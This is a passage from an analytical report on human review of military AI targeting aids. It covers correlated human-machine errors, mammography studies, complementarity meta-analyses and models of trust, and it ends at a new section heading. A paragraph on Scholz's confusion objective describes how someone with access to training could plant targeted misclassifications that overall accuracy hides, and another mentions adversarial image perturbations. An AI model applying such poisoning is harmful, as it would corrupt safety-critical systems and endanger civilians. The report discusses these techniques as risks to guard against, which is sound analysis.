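The last term, the covariance, is positive when films that are hard for the tool also tend to be hard for the reader, and negative when films that are hard for one tend to be easier for the other. Strigini and his colleagues therefore wanted to know when a designer should make a tool less accurate overall so that its failures differ more from the reader's.

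The vehicle example shows how large this term can be. Suppose 90% of civilian vehicles are in clear view and 10% are partly hidden. The machine errs on 1% of the clear ones and 41% of the hidden ones, and the reviewer errs on 5% and 55%. Their overall error rates are still 5% and 10%, but both now misidentify the same 2.3% of civilian vehicles, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between their errors. This correlation arises because the hidden vehicles are harder for both to identify, even when the reviewer neither defers to the machine nor hurries.

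Such a correlation can arise in at least four ways in a war. The first two are inferences from the mathematics, because the screening research involved no enemy.

- **Shared sensor data.** If the reviewer sees only the image that the machine classified, then glare, blur or a missing part of the scene affects both.
- **Shared deception.** A dummy gun barrel on a civilian lorry may fool software and people alike. The enemy can also change the mix of cases. If fighting moves into woodland and half of all vehicles are partly hidden, the machine's error rate in the example rises to 21% and the reviewer's to 30%, and 11.3% of civilian vehicles get through.
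- **Automation bias.** The reviewer may interpret an unclear image to fit the machine's answer.
- **Time pressure.** A reviewer who approves a mark without looking at it repeats whatever error the machine has made, and a hurried look may be little better.

Some deceptions affect only the machine. In the book edited by Abbass and colleagues, Scholz notes that an adversary can easily alter images in ways that people cannot see but that cause classifiers to err. A person who looks at the image is a good safeguard against this attack, because the alteration does not change what they see.

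A second person or machine also helps only with the part of the task that both perform. In the screening system, Strigini and colleagues separated noticing a feature from judging whether it is cancer. The tool helps with noticing, but the reader judges alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader and the tool each fail to notice 10% of cancers independently, and that the reader misjudges 10% of the cancers that either has noticed. Then 1% of cancers go unnoticed and 9.9% are misjudged, so the system misses 10.9%. Even a tool that noticed every cancer would reduce this only to 10%. A coastline search divided by the Fitts list has the same weakness, because nothing catches the operator's wrong identifications.

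### When readers saw the computer's answer

The covariance formula assumes that the tool does not influence the reader. For readers who see the films and the tool's highlights together, Strigini and colleagues used a more general formula:

P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | tool succeeds) × P(tool succeeds) + P(reader fails | tool fails) × P(tool fails).

By this formula, a better tool might bring no benefit. Suppose a tool misses 10% of cancers, and readers miss 10% of the cancers it highlights and 40% of those it does not. Readers then miss 13% overall. An improved tool misses only 5%, but readers come to depend on it and miss 70% of the cancers it does not highlight. If they still miss 10% of those it does highlight, they again miss 13% overall.

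Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, tested how readers behave when the tool fails. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of films with the tool's output available. Thirty of the sets showed cancers, and the tool had failed on an unusually high share of these (20 of the 30 according to the paper's methods section, but half according to its abstract). All the readers had used the tool in an earlier trial, in which it missed about a third of cancers. The researchers chose the new films so that the tool's poorer performance would not be obvious.

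The readers detected only 52% of the cancers. The researchers suspected that the films were simply hard to read, so they gave the same films to 19 other readers without the tool. The second group found significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the tool had missed. Using the tool apparently made readers worse at making up for its failures.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups may account for part of the gap. The films were also not typical, since fewer than 1% of the women screened in practice have cancer. But the set-up resembles one military danger quite closely, because people learned how reliable a machine was in one set of conditions and then, without being warned, used it in conditions where it performed much worse. Accidents with air defence systems and experiments on simulated lethal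 decisions are more directly relevant to war.

An average can also conceal that a machine improves some decisions and worsens others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. They warned that common assessment methods can miss cases in which a computer aid makes decisions worse, and used regression to estimate its effect on individual decisions. A force testing a targeting aid would likewise need to break down the results, at least by the difficulty of each case and whether the machine was right.

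### When a combination can beat its parts

Complementarity is a stricter test than reducing one kind of error, because the human-machine pair must outperform both the person and the machine working alone. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) set a stricter test still, asking when a person and a machine together outperform both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This question is practical for an armed force, which could spend the same money on a second reviewer or a second classifier.

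In one study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as boat, truck and bear, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same 4,800 images. A statistical model then combined the answers, giving more weight to confident ones. The confidence scores of a person and a machine had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. People and machines do make different mistakes, although their confidence scores are still clearly correlated.

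The condition for complementarity depends on these correlations and on how well each party can tell right labels from wrong ones. Call this ability d_H for the human and d_M for the machine, measured relative to the random variation in their scores. Assume that this variation is the same for both. The strength of each combination is then

r_HM = √((d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ_HM d_H d_M) / (1 − ρ_HM²))
r_HH = d_H √(2 / (1 + ρ_HH))
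r_MM = d_M √(2 / (1 + ρ_MM))

and a human-machine pair wins when r_HM is larger than both r_HH and r_MM. For their graph of this condition, Steyvers and colleagues used correlations of 0.33 for the mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two machines. With these values, the mixed pair wins only if d_M is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times d_H. If human and machine failures were uncorrelated, the range would widen to between about 0.5 and 2.4 times. A machine far worse than the human adds too little, and beside a machine far better than the human, a second machine is more useful than a person.

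A less accurate partner can therefore still be useful if it makes different errors. In the experiment, a machine that was less accurate than a person sometimes improved that person's answers more than a second person would have. But the participants never saw the machine's answers, so they could neither defer to them nor ignore them. The improvement came from carefully combining independent judgements by calculation, and a reviewer who sees an image the machine has already marked will probably do less well.

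The accuracy of the combination depends heavily on confidence. On the most distorted images, the combination was right 63.6% of the time when the model had only the two parties' answers, and 74.8% when it also had their confidence and a record of which categories each tended to confuse. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives just two requirements: both parties must be more accurate when more confident, and their errors must differ. A reviewer who is always sure fails the first requirement, as does a machine that is confidently wrong about unfamiliar vehicles.

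### What a hundred experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to see how often people and AI achieve complementarity when they actually work together. Each experiment tested the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses each of the 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

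On average, humans and AI working together did better than humans alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the human was better alone, adding the AI produced a gain over both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding the human produced a loss compared with the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

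| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, which would fit both rows of the table. If they are right, the better a targeting machine becomes relative to its reviewers, the less able the reviewers will be to tell which of its recommendations to reject.

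The effect also differed by kind of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options, combining human and machine led to losses (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the average was positive (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 comparisons and its confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Approving or vetoing a target is a decision task, whereas drafting several plans for a patrol is closer to creation, so AI may be better suited to staff work than to target approval. This is an inference, since the analysis compared civilian tasks.

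There are several reasons not to apply the average loss directly to weapons. The results varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers could explain only part of the variation. The participants included doctors but also students and online workers. The baseline was the better of two measured scores, which makes it slightly too high because chance tends to inflate the higher score. The AI systems were also at least three years older than those of 2026.

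The most important reason is that the experiments measured overall accuracy, which counts every error equally, whereas a commander may accept many lost targets to avoid one attack on civilians. A reviewer can therefore lower a system's accuracy and still make it safer. Vaccaro and colleagues note that comparing the team with the human alone makes sense where full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, so the gain of 0.64 matters most to someone who believes the law requires a human decision. The loss of 0.54 matters to someone choosing between a reviewed machine and an unreviewed one.

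The analysis also found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. This is compatible with the image experiment, where confidence was useful because a statistical model weighted it. People who see "87% confident" on a screen have to decide for themselves how much weight to give it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer an explanation of why advice from an accurate machine can make people's decisions worse. They split the effect of the advice into two parts:

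Gain from advice = v(A | H) − B

Here H stands for the human's information, not the human's failure, and A is the AI's signal. The first term, v(A | H), is how much the signal could reduce expected loss if a human who already has H used it perfectly. B is the loss from using it imperfectly. Advice does harm when B is larger than v(A | H).

Correlation neglect is one kind of imperfect use of AI, in which people treat its recommendation as independent evidence although it draws on some of the same facts that they have already considered. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a vehicle is a target and sees a thermal image that raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Software that has analysed the same image also reports 3 to 1. The report adds no new evidence, so the reviewer should stay at 75%. A reviewer who treats it as independent evidence multiplies the two odds and gets 9 to 1, or 90%.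 If the rules require 85% certainty, the reviewer will approve an attack that the evidence does not justify.

In the model, the best arrangement depends on the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's information that the human already has. With little overlap, even a weak AI's advice helps people, until the AI is good enough to do better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI's advice makes people perform worse, so it is best to withhold it until the AI improves. With high overlap, advice is never worth giving, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone.

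Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone eventually performs best in every case if it keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. Their model assumes that the only goal is to minimise expected loss. It leaves out accountability and the possibility that an enemy could study the AI and exploit its weaknesses. The conclusion is still a serious challenge to the expectation that human review will remain valuable without training or redesign.

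The model also helps with choosing equipment. When an AI draws on a fixed pool of sources, the overlap stays roughly the same as the AI improves. Better software for the same camera would therefore do little to make the reviewer's check more independent. Giving the reviewer a radar track or patrol report that the software has not used would probably do more. Two pieces of evidence can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If neither the camera nor the patrol report alone provides the certainty an attack requires, each is worthless for that decision until someone combines them.

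Testing the human and the machine separately cannot show how independent their judgements are. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Peng and colleagues that, except under restrictive conditions, no rule for combining the two is guaranteed to outperform both without data on how their judgements vary together. Such data are scarce even in medicine. Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025) found comparatively few studies that follow human-machine decisions as they happen in real clinical settings (*Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*).

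### Deferring chosen cases to the human

If reviewers have time for only some cases, a designer can choose which ones they see. In a method called learning to defer, the software decides most cases and passes the rest to a person. In the 106 experiments, people nearly always made the final decision on every case. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

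Deferral reduces error only if the human is more accurate than the machine on the cases it hands over. In the example with partly hidden vehicles, a designer might let the machine decide on the clear vehicles and leave the hidden ones to the reviewer. The machine errs on 41% of the hidden vehicles but the reviewer errs on 55%, so 6.4% of civilian vehicles are wrongly cleared for attack, compared with 5% for the machine alone. If the force attacks a hidden vehicle only when both the machine and the reviewer identify it as a target, the figure falls to 3.2%, because both must make the same mistake before a hidden civilian vehicle is attacked.

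The machine also has to recognise its hard cases. I-Connect007, a trade publication, reported the launch of a DARPA program called Competency-Aware Machine Learning, which aimed to build systems that continuously assess their own performance as conditions such as weather and lighting change. If this works, a system would send cases affected by glare or fog to the reviewer. Self-assessment would help less against an enemy who had found a way to make the software give wrong answers with high confidence, because those cases would never reach a person. A force could guard against this by also sending the reviewer a random sample of high-confidence cases.

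### Asking for the human's judgement first

A reviewer who judges the case before seeing the machine's answer cannot be biased by that answer. Strigini and colleagues preferred this order for breast screening, but doubted that readers would keep to it unless something made them. Readers in the 2004 experiment were told to look at the films in the normal way first, and those with the tool still found fewer cancers. A stronger version would withhold the software's decision until reviewers had recorded their own. This is a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they accept a recommendation.

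The reviewer's first judgement is useful only if seeing a vehicle on the screen does not reveal that the machine has marked it. The software would therefore have to mix in unmarked vehicles. At 45 seconds per image, adding one unmarked image for every marked one would double the reviewer's work. The method also does not address errors that arise because the reviewer and the machine find the same vehicles difficult or use the same sensor data. In the example, the reviewer would still miss 46% of the machine's errors solely because hidden vehicles are hard for both.

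Recording a reviewer's confidence along with their first judgement takes little extra effort. In the photograph experiment, it raised the accuracy of the combination on the most distorted images from 70.7% to 72.2%, even when the combination already included the machine's confidence. A force could treat disagreement between a confident reviewer and a confident machine as a reason to gather more information before attacking.

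### Shaping the machine's errors

Designers can also change which mistakes the machine makes. *How wrong is wrong* (2025), a slide presentation that uses a fighter jet and an airliner as its example, points out that a classifier's accuracy does not show how bad its errors are. It recommends choosing systems whose patterns of error are tolerable where people will use them.

In his chapter of the book edited by Abbass and colleagues, Scholz proposed training a classifier towards a chosen pattern of errors. Ordinary training penalises all wrong answers alike. Scholz's method, the "confusion objective", starts with a table u in which the designer gives each pair of true class i and predicted class j a weight u_ij. Training then minimises

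E = −Σ_i Σ_j u_ij log(Σ_m t_im y_mj).

For each example m, t_im is 1 if the true class is i and 0 otherwise, and y_mj is the probability that the classifier gives to class j. The inner sum is the total probability given to j on examples whose true class is i. A large weight on the correct answer for one class makes the classifier more likely to predict that class. Training does not encourage a confusion whose weight is zero.

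Scholz tested the method on handwritten digits. The digit 4 is like a target, and the other digits are like civilian vehicles. With ordinary training, a simple classifier missed 56 of 982 fours and wrongly labelled 88 other digits as fours. When Scholz set the weights to discourage false fours, they fell from 88 to 10, but missed fours rose from 56 to 229 and overall accuracy dropped from 93% to 89%. A milder setting produced 32 false fours and 126 missed ones.

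The improvement was much smaller on handwriting from other collections, which the classifier had not been trained on. In one, the stricter setting cut the false fours from 91 to 45, and in another only from 17 to 15. This is discouraging for use in war, because the vehicles, weather and camouflage will differ from the training data. Some pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, were so alike that mistaking the first for the second less often meant mistaking the second for the first more often. A deeper network did not give Scholz noticeably more control.

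He also showed that someone could use the same method to plant errors. One classifier learned to label 929 of 1,028 sevens as zeros, while its performance on other digits hardly changed. Someone with access to the training process could do the same to a targeting system, and an overall accuracy figure might not reveal it.

No human reviewer took part in these experiments. In principle, a designer could use the method to steer the machine towards mistakes that people catch easily, which is the trade that Strigini and colleagues had in mind. The designer would first need to measure which mistakes reviewers catch.

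Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, object to penalising some errors more than others during training at all. In two applications, they found that this common practice can backfire, and that training the model without regard to the user's priorities and adjusting its predictions afterwards worked better. Scholz's formula differs from the usual ones, so their result does not directly refute his method, but a designer should test the simpler approach first.

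For vehicles, this would mean training the machine to estimate the probability that a vehicle is a target, then choosing the probability above which it marks the vehicle. Suppose a wrong attack is 19 times as bad as a lost target. Without a reviewer, the machine should mark a vehicle only when it is more than 95% sure. With a reviewer who vetoes a tenth of correct marks and misses 49% of the machine's errors, the threshold falls to about 91%. A designer who assumed that the reviewer and the machine fail independently, and so expected the reviewer to miss only 10% of the machine's errors, would set the threshold at about 68%.

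## What is being trusted, and how can trust be measured?

An officer who asks whether to trust a targeting system may be asking about the machine itself, the interaction between the machine and its operator, or the whole unit that will carry out the mission. Each requires different evidence.

### Trust in the machine

Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, looked for the properties that make a machine worthy of trust. She took a model from business management, T = f(C, I), in which trust depends on competence (C), which covers skills, reliability and experience, and integrity (I), which covers motives, honesty and character. A ship's compass, for example, is trustworthy if sailors can rely on it to find north while the ship pitches. Devitt counts adaptability as a higher form of reliability, as when a handler relies on a rescue dog to adapt and dig in its first avalanche.

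The best reason to place trust in the machine is that testers can examine it before anyone depends on it. Its performance also seems to affect operators' trust more than its explanations do. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a US military study in which people worked with a simulated robotic mule accompanying a squad of soldiers. Their trust fell when the mule made errors, and showing them more information about the mule did not reduce the drop. In another study, on reconnaissance, explanations from a capable and reliable robot had no significant effect on trust.

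Integrity is harder to find in a machine. Devitt suggested that it might matter only in the engineers and companies behind a system, as long as they report its specifications honestly to regulators and other experts, in which case half of her model describes the manufacturer. Competence also depends on the job. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) gives the example of a highly lethal drone that a regular unit fighting an equal enemy might find very trustworthy but peacekeepers might find deeply untrustworthy.

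### Trust between operator and machine

*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) locates trust in the interaction between two parties. One delegates a task and becomes vulnerable by doing so, and the other accepts the task and carries it out. For this to count as trust, the second party must understand what trust is and be free to refuse. On this view, a person who relies on a machine that lacks this understanding has only confidence in its performance. The paper argues that when such a machine fails, people regard its maker as untrustworthy. It offers the distinction between trust and confidence as a guiding principle and accepts that other researchers would call both trust.

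This view explains why people can react differently to the same machine. In an Army Research Laboratory study that Konaev and colleagues describe, researchers sorted people into four groups by background, personality, response to uncertainty and first impressions of automation. The groups' facial expressions showed that they reacted differently to the same automated driving. A change to the display that helps one group might therefore be unnecessary for another.

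Abbass and colleagues treat mutual trust as two separate one-way relationships: the human's trust in the machine and the machine's trust in the human. For example, an operator may be right to rely on an aircraft's navigation even when the aircraft would be wrong to hand the operator a decision because the operator is busy with another vehicle.

Taken strictly, though, the condition excludes almost all military equipment, which cannot refuse a task or understand a promise. A good relationship does not guarantee a good result either, since an operator and an aircraft may each have an accurate model of what the other can do and still fail because neither can see through fog.

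### Trust in the whole unit

A commander has to decide whether to send a particular group of people and machines on a particular mission, and this is the question that fits the Australian definition of 2016. The best argument for asking it is that testing the operator and the machine separately misses the errors they share. RUSI, a British defence think tank, adds that trust in military AI requires changes in organisation, command, culture and leadership as well as good data and interpretable software.

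Testing the whole unit has two drawbacks. A failed trial doesn't show which part to repair, and the evidence quickly goes out of date. Konaev and colleagues warn that trust earned in one setting may not carry over to new surroundings, machines or human teammates. Ten operators, three software versions and four kinds of terrain give 120 combinations, and no armed force will test them all. For most combinations, a commander has to reason from tests of the parts and a few trials of the whole.

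People outside the unit also have to decide whether to trust it. According to *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), armed forces need the trust of their own personnel, the public and allies. Voters and allied generals rarely see the machine or its operator at work, so they have to judge the institution that deploys both.

### When depending on someone pays

Abbass and colleagues describe trust as a game between a truster, who may delegate a task, and a trustee, who may honour the trust or betray it.

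| Truster | Trustee | Truster receives | Trustee receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not trust | Has no task | 0 | 0 |
| Trusts | Honours the trust | G | Z |
| Trusts | Betrays it | −R | W |

G is positive and W is larger than Z, so the trustee can always gain an extra W − Z by betraying the truster. Abbass and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when G + Z > W. Suppose that G and Z are both 2, W is 3 and R is 5. A selfish trustee who plays only once will betray the truster to gain the extra 1. A truster who foresees this will refuse to trust, and both will receive 0 instead of 2.

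The game applies to an army and a contractor that can save money by skipping tests. If the army can impose a penalty of 2 for skipped tests, W falls from 3 to 1 and the contractor does better by running them.

A machine has no use for Z or W and feels no temptation, so the truster faces a bet instead of an opponent's choice. If the machine succeeds with probability p, depending on it pays when

pG − (1 − p)R > 0, which means p > R / (G + R).

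Suppose sending an aircraft to search a stretch of coast saves a patrol boat one hour if the search succeeds and loses it nine hours if the search fails. Then G is 1, R is 9, and the aircraft must succeed more than 90% of the time to save time on average. A 95% success rate saves an average of half an hour per search, while an 85% rate loses half an hour.

If an operator catches half of the failures before they cause any loss, the average loss from a failure falls from 9 hours to 4.5, and the aircraft needs to succeed only 82% of the time to be worth sending. A tester who assessed the aircraft alone would reject one that succeeds 85% of the time. With the operator, that aircraft gains an average of 0.175 hours per search, so it is worth sending as long as the operator's checking takes less than about ten minutes of patrol time per search.

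The calculation also changes if not relying on the machine would cause losses. For example, Konaev and colleagues cite an estimate by RAND, an American research institute, that a supply convoy with soldiers only in the lead truck would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk. If the alternative to the machine has an expected value V, the machine's probability of success, p, must exceed (R + V) / (G + R). In the coastal example, an alternative that loses two hours on average lowers the required success rate from 90% to 70%. These figures assume that p is known, but an enemy who learns how the aircraft searches can lower p without the other side noticing.

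### Calibrated trust

The psychologist Bonnie Muir developed an early model of how people should calibrate their trust in a machine. As Abbass and colleagues summarise it, trust is the sum of three expectations, which are that the natural and moral order will persist, that the other party will perform competently, and that it will meet its responsibilities. Muir wanted users to have training, data on how predictable the machine is, information about its intentions, plenty of practice with it, and the ability to change which functions they give it. When trust is badly calibrated, the designer should find out which expectation is wrong. An operator who overrates an aircraft's camera needs different training from one who wrongly assumes the aircraft will avoid civilian airspace.

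John Lee and Katrina See's widely used 2004 review defined trust as an attitude, which may not match a person's reliance on the machine. Abbass and colleagues present a table, based on experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, that relates trust to reliance. When the automation performs better than the person, trust leads to appropriate reliance and distrust leads to disuse. When the automation performs worse, trust leads to misuse and distrust leads to self-reliance, which is the right choice in that case.

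In those experiments, people who had never used an automated aid tended to think well of it and misused it when it was worse than their own judgement. After working with it, they tended to disuse it, even when it was better than they were. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated the disuse. Practice alone therefore did not calibrate trust, contrary to what Muir's advice might suggest. Armed forces can provide such feedback in training, but in combat nobody may ever learn whether a distant vehicle was a target.

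The table also rests on the assumption that people rely on what they trust. Suppose a tester looks only at overall trust while two operators each judge 100 images from a coastal search with the help of software. On the 80 clear images, the software is right 95% of the time and an operator working alone 85%. On the 20 images with glare, the software is right 40% of the time and an operator working alone 75%. Both operators give the software six out of seven on a trust questionnaire, and both accept its answer on 80 of the 100 images.

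| Outcome | Who judges these images better | What the operator does | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reliance | Software | Accepts the software's answer | 80 | 60 |
| Disuse | Software | Judges alone | 0 | 20 |
| Misuse | Operator | Accepts the software's answer | 0 | 20 |
| Self-reliance | Operator | Judges alone | 20 | 0 |
| Expected correct answers | | | 91 | 82 |

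The software alone would get 84 images right and an operator alone would get 83. The second operator therefore does worse with the software than either would alone, despite reporting the same trust as the first. Both operators accept 80% of the software's answers, which is close to its average accuracy, so a tester who compared only averages would consider both well calibrated. The tester would see the difference only after sorting the images by whether the software or an operator judges them better.

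### Questionnaires, behaviour and the body

Questionnaires measure the attitude directly and cost little, but researchers disagree about what they should ask. Jian and colleagues found that people treat trust and distrust as opposites, so one scale should be enough. Lewicki and colleagues argued that the two can coexist, because a person can trust someone for one purpose and distrust them for another. An operator may trust an aircraft to stay airborne but not to recognise boats, and a single score would not show the difference.

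Wood favours a measure by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that separately scores trust in the other party's reliability, capability, sincerity and ethics. The first two make up performance trust and the last two moral trust. Separate scores are useful for weapons because a system designed to hold its fire when civilians are near may strike less reliably, and an overall score would mix its lower reliability with its greater care.

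Even a detailed questionnaire doesn't measure how much is at stake when someone relies on a machine. Abbass and colleagues distinguish a person's opinion of how trustworthy a machine is from how much trust a given decision requires. Someone who thinks highly of a machine but gives it only trivial tasks takes little risk. High scores after a safe exercise are therefore weak evidence of whether soldiers will rely on the machine under fire.

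Researchers can instead watch whether people follow the machine. In a flight simulator study that Konaev and colleagues report, 25 pilots missed 55% of the automation's failures, such as wrongly loaded altitudes. All of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. More experienced pilots were less likely to detect the failures. A questionnaire could not have shown this, but researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone why people follow a machine. People may trust it, be under orders or have no time to check. Devitt points out that people accept the privacy policies of online services they do not trust, because they want the services.

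Physiological measures can track an operator from moment to moment without interrupting the work. Researchers have used recordings of brain activity to follow anxiety and vigilance, and facial expressions to estimate trust in automated vehicles. An eye tracker can record how often an operator looks at the original sensor picture after the software has classified it. But an operator may look less often because of trust, tiredness or a fault on another vehicle. Researchers need other evidence to tell why any of these signals has changed.

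For safety, the most informative measure is a record of which of the machine's answers the operator accepted or rejected, and whether the machine was right each time. Questionnaires and eye tracking can help explain the pattern in that record, but they cannot replace it, because the two operators in the coastal example might fill in a questionnaire identically and look at the screen equally often.

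Many experiments also leave out the vulnerability that defines trust. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review by researchers at Johns Hopkins and Northeastern universities, criticises an earlier survey of trust in AI for this. The survey defined trust as willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor or control the other party, but then reported that people had more trust in a robot they controlled. If control makes people less vulnerable, the experiment behind that finding may have measured comfort or confidence instead. The reviewers' own experiment placed people in virtual reality beside a robot that could save or betray them at the edge of a drop, and recorded whether the person or the robot took the dangerous tasks. It created a sense of danger, but participants still knew that they could not really fall.

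### Whether trust is the right word

Heather Roff and David Danks made the best-known philosophical objection to trusting autonomous weapons. *Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) distinguishes trust based on predictability from interpersonal trust, which rests on understanding another's values, beliefs and dispositions. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* (2016), Danks used his computer as an example of the first kind and his wife as an example of the second.

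In the slides for their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks reach the paradoxical conclusion that more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. They argue that soldiers need only predictability from ordinary equipment but need interpersonal trust in one another. Battles change quickly and no training covers every situation, so soldiers have to know why a comrade acts in order to guess what the comrade will do next. An autonomous weapon is unlike ordinary equipment because it may behave in new ways even in familiar conditions. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so soldiers cannot understand its reasons as they would a comrade's.

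This is awkward for the Australian programme because Scholz and Reid defined autonomy by openness to events nobody had planned for, which also makes a machine hard to predict. Devitt's rescue dog example suggests that a commander may not need to know which route a vehicle will take, as long as it reliably stays within an area and holds its fire near civilians. Wood likewise argues that international humanitarian law already requires weapons to be predictable enough for combatants to control their effects. But relying on limits on behaviour works only if designers can state and test them in advance, and it does not help when an enemy creates a situation the tests did not cover.

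Wood also replies that people trust one another even though human minds are opaque. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because soldiers share an experience of fear, loyalty and exhaustion that helps them predict one another. People have no such shared experience to help them predict a neural network.

*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* goes further than Roff and Danks. It argues that machines have nothing to lose, so they cannot share or understand human vulnerability, and people have no basis for confidence that machines will act in their interests. It also argues that control removes the opportunity for trust, because people do not need to trust a machine whose actions they determine. Governments discussing the regulation of autonomous weapons have mostly spoken of control. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that the idea of relying on trust in the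 system hardly appears in those discussions.

Part of this dispute is about what "trust" means. RUSI counts a person's expectations of an AI's behaviour as trust without assuming that the AI has intentions or morals. In that sense, soldiers can trust a machine that does not care about them. Control also does not remove dependence, since an operator with a stop button still relies on the display to show the danger and on the radio link to carry the command. The philosophers' warning still matters in practice, because a soldier who hears a machine described as a trusted teammate may expect it to look after the squad in a situation its designers never considered.

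### Operators as animal handlers

Soldiers already work with animals, which are neither equipment nor people. Roff and Danks's slides propose giving each autonomous weapon a specialist handler, as military animals have, along with joint training for the whole unit and a new way of developing and buying weapons. Military Ethics' *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British training card, instead lists their proposals as better operator training, transparent design and continuous evaluation, and does not mention the handler.

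In 2026, Wood used combat dogs as a model to argue that trust comes more from familiarity than from transparency. Dog owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Wood concedes that owners are not always better at predicting behaviour, and that a handler also needs some technical knowledge.

Under his proposal, handlers would start working with the system while engineers are still training it. They would study the data, watch the system's mistakes and try to trick or break it. On operations, the handler would decide when to let the system act, halt a strike that seemed too dangerous and bear responsibility for the outcome. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. This is closer to an apprenticeship than to the usual practice of handing an operator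 a finished product. The handler's role resembles that of the mahouts Feldman and colleagues proposed for combat AI.

Wood lists several ways machines differ from dogs. A fault can spread through a network to many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. Machines fail because of jamming, programming errors or poisoned data, so a handler's ability to sense fear or frenzy in an animal is of no use. Handlers may also become too attached. Wood cites a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, although armed forces use such robots to avoid risking people. He suggests pairing the handler with the software instead of the vehicle, so that the handler keeps the same partner if the vehicle is lost.

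Wood argues from analogy and reports no experiment with handlers. Some existing evidence is unfavourable. Dzindolet and colleagues found that experience with an aid led people to disuse it unless they also received feedback, and in the flight simulator the more experienced pilots detected fewer failures. A software update can also change a machine's behaviour overnight, after which the handler's instincts may be wrong. The proposal would also need more staff, because a handler who knows one system deeply cannot easily operate many different ones alone. Its most promising part is deliberately making the system fail, which would teach handlers when not to rely on it. An experiment could compare handlers trained this way with ordinary operators on images that neither group had seen.

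### What defence research has studied

Such experiments were a small part of the American effort when Konaev and colleagues examined it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They found that defence research concentrated on building trust into the machine, through features such as reliability, robustness and explanations, and paid less attention to trust in human-machine teams. In the budget documents they used, which covered the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA for 2020, only 18 of 789 research items on autonomy (about 2%) and 11 of 287 on AI (about 4%) mentioned the word "trust".

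The count is a rough guide, because a project on how operators respond to explanations might never use the word "trust", and a project that does might study only software. Konaev and colleagues acknowledged that many other items mentioned related qualities such as transparency and predictability. They thought the engineering work was not enough without research on the people who would use the machines. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) similarly described trust in such systems among armed forces as underdeveloped and "significantly under-researched".

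Later documents show more attention to people. According to the British training card, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 requires qualified and experienced personnel as well as transparent design and continuous assessment. Wood still complained in 2026 that much of the debate on human-machine teaming assumes a fully trained AI and ignores what operators could learn while engineers train it. The directive sets requirements and Wood's complaint concerns the literature, so neither shows whether defence departments have changed how they divide their research money. CSET's figures are firm only for the 2020 budget, and testing whether they still hold would require a new count that also looks at what each project measures.

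## How well do people supervise and work with uncrewed vehicles?

Since the mid-2010s, military researchers have put one person in charge of six, twelve or seventeen uncrewed vehicles, mostly in simulation, and recorded how quickly and accurately that person responded. In other experiments, researchers deliberately made the software give bad advice to see whether operators would notice.

### Commanding vehicles by calling plays

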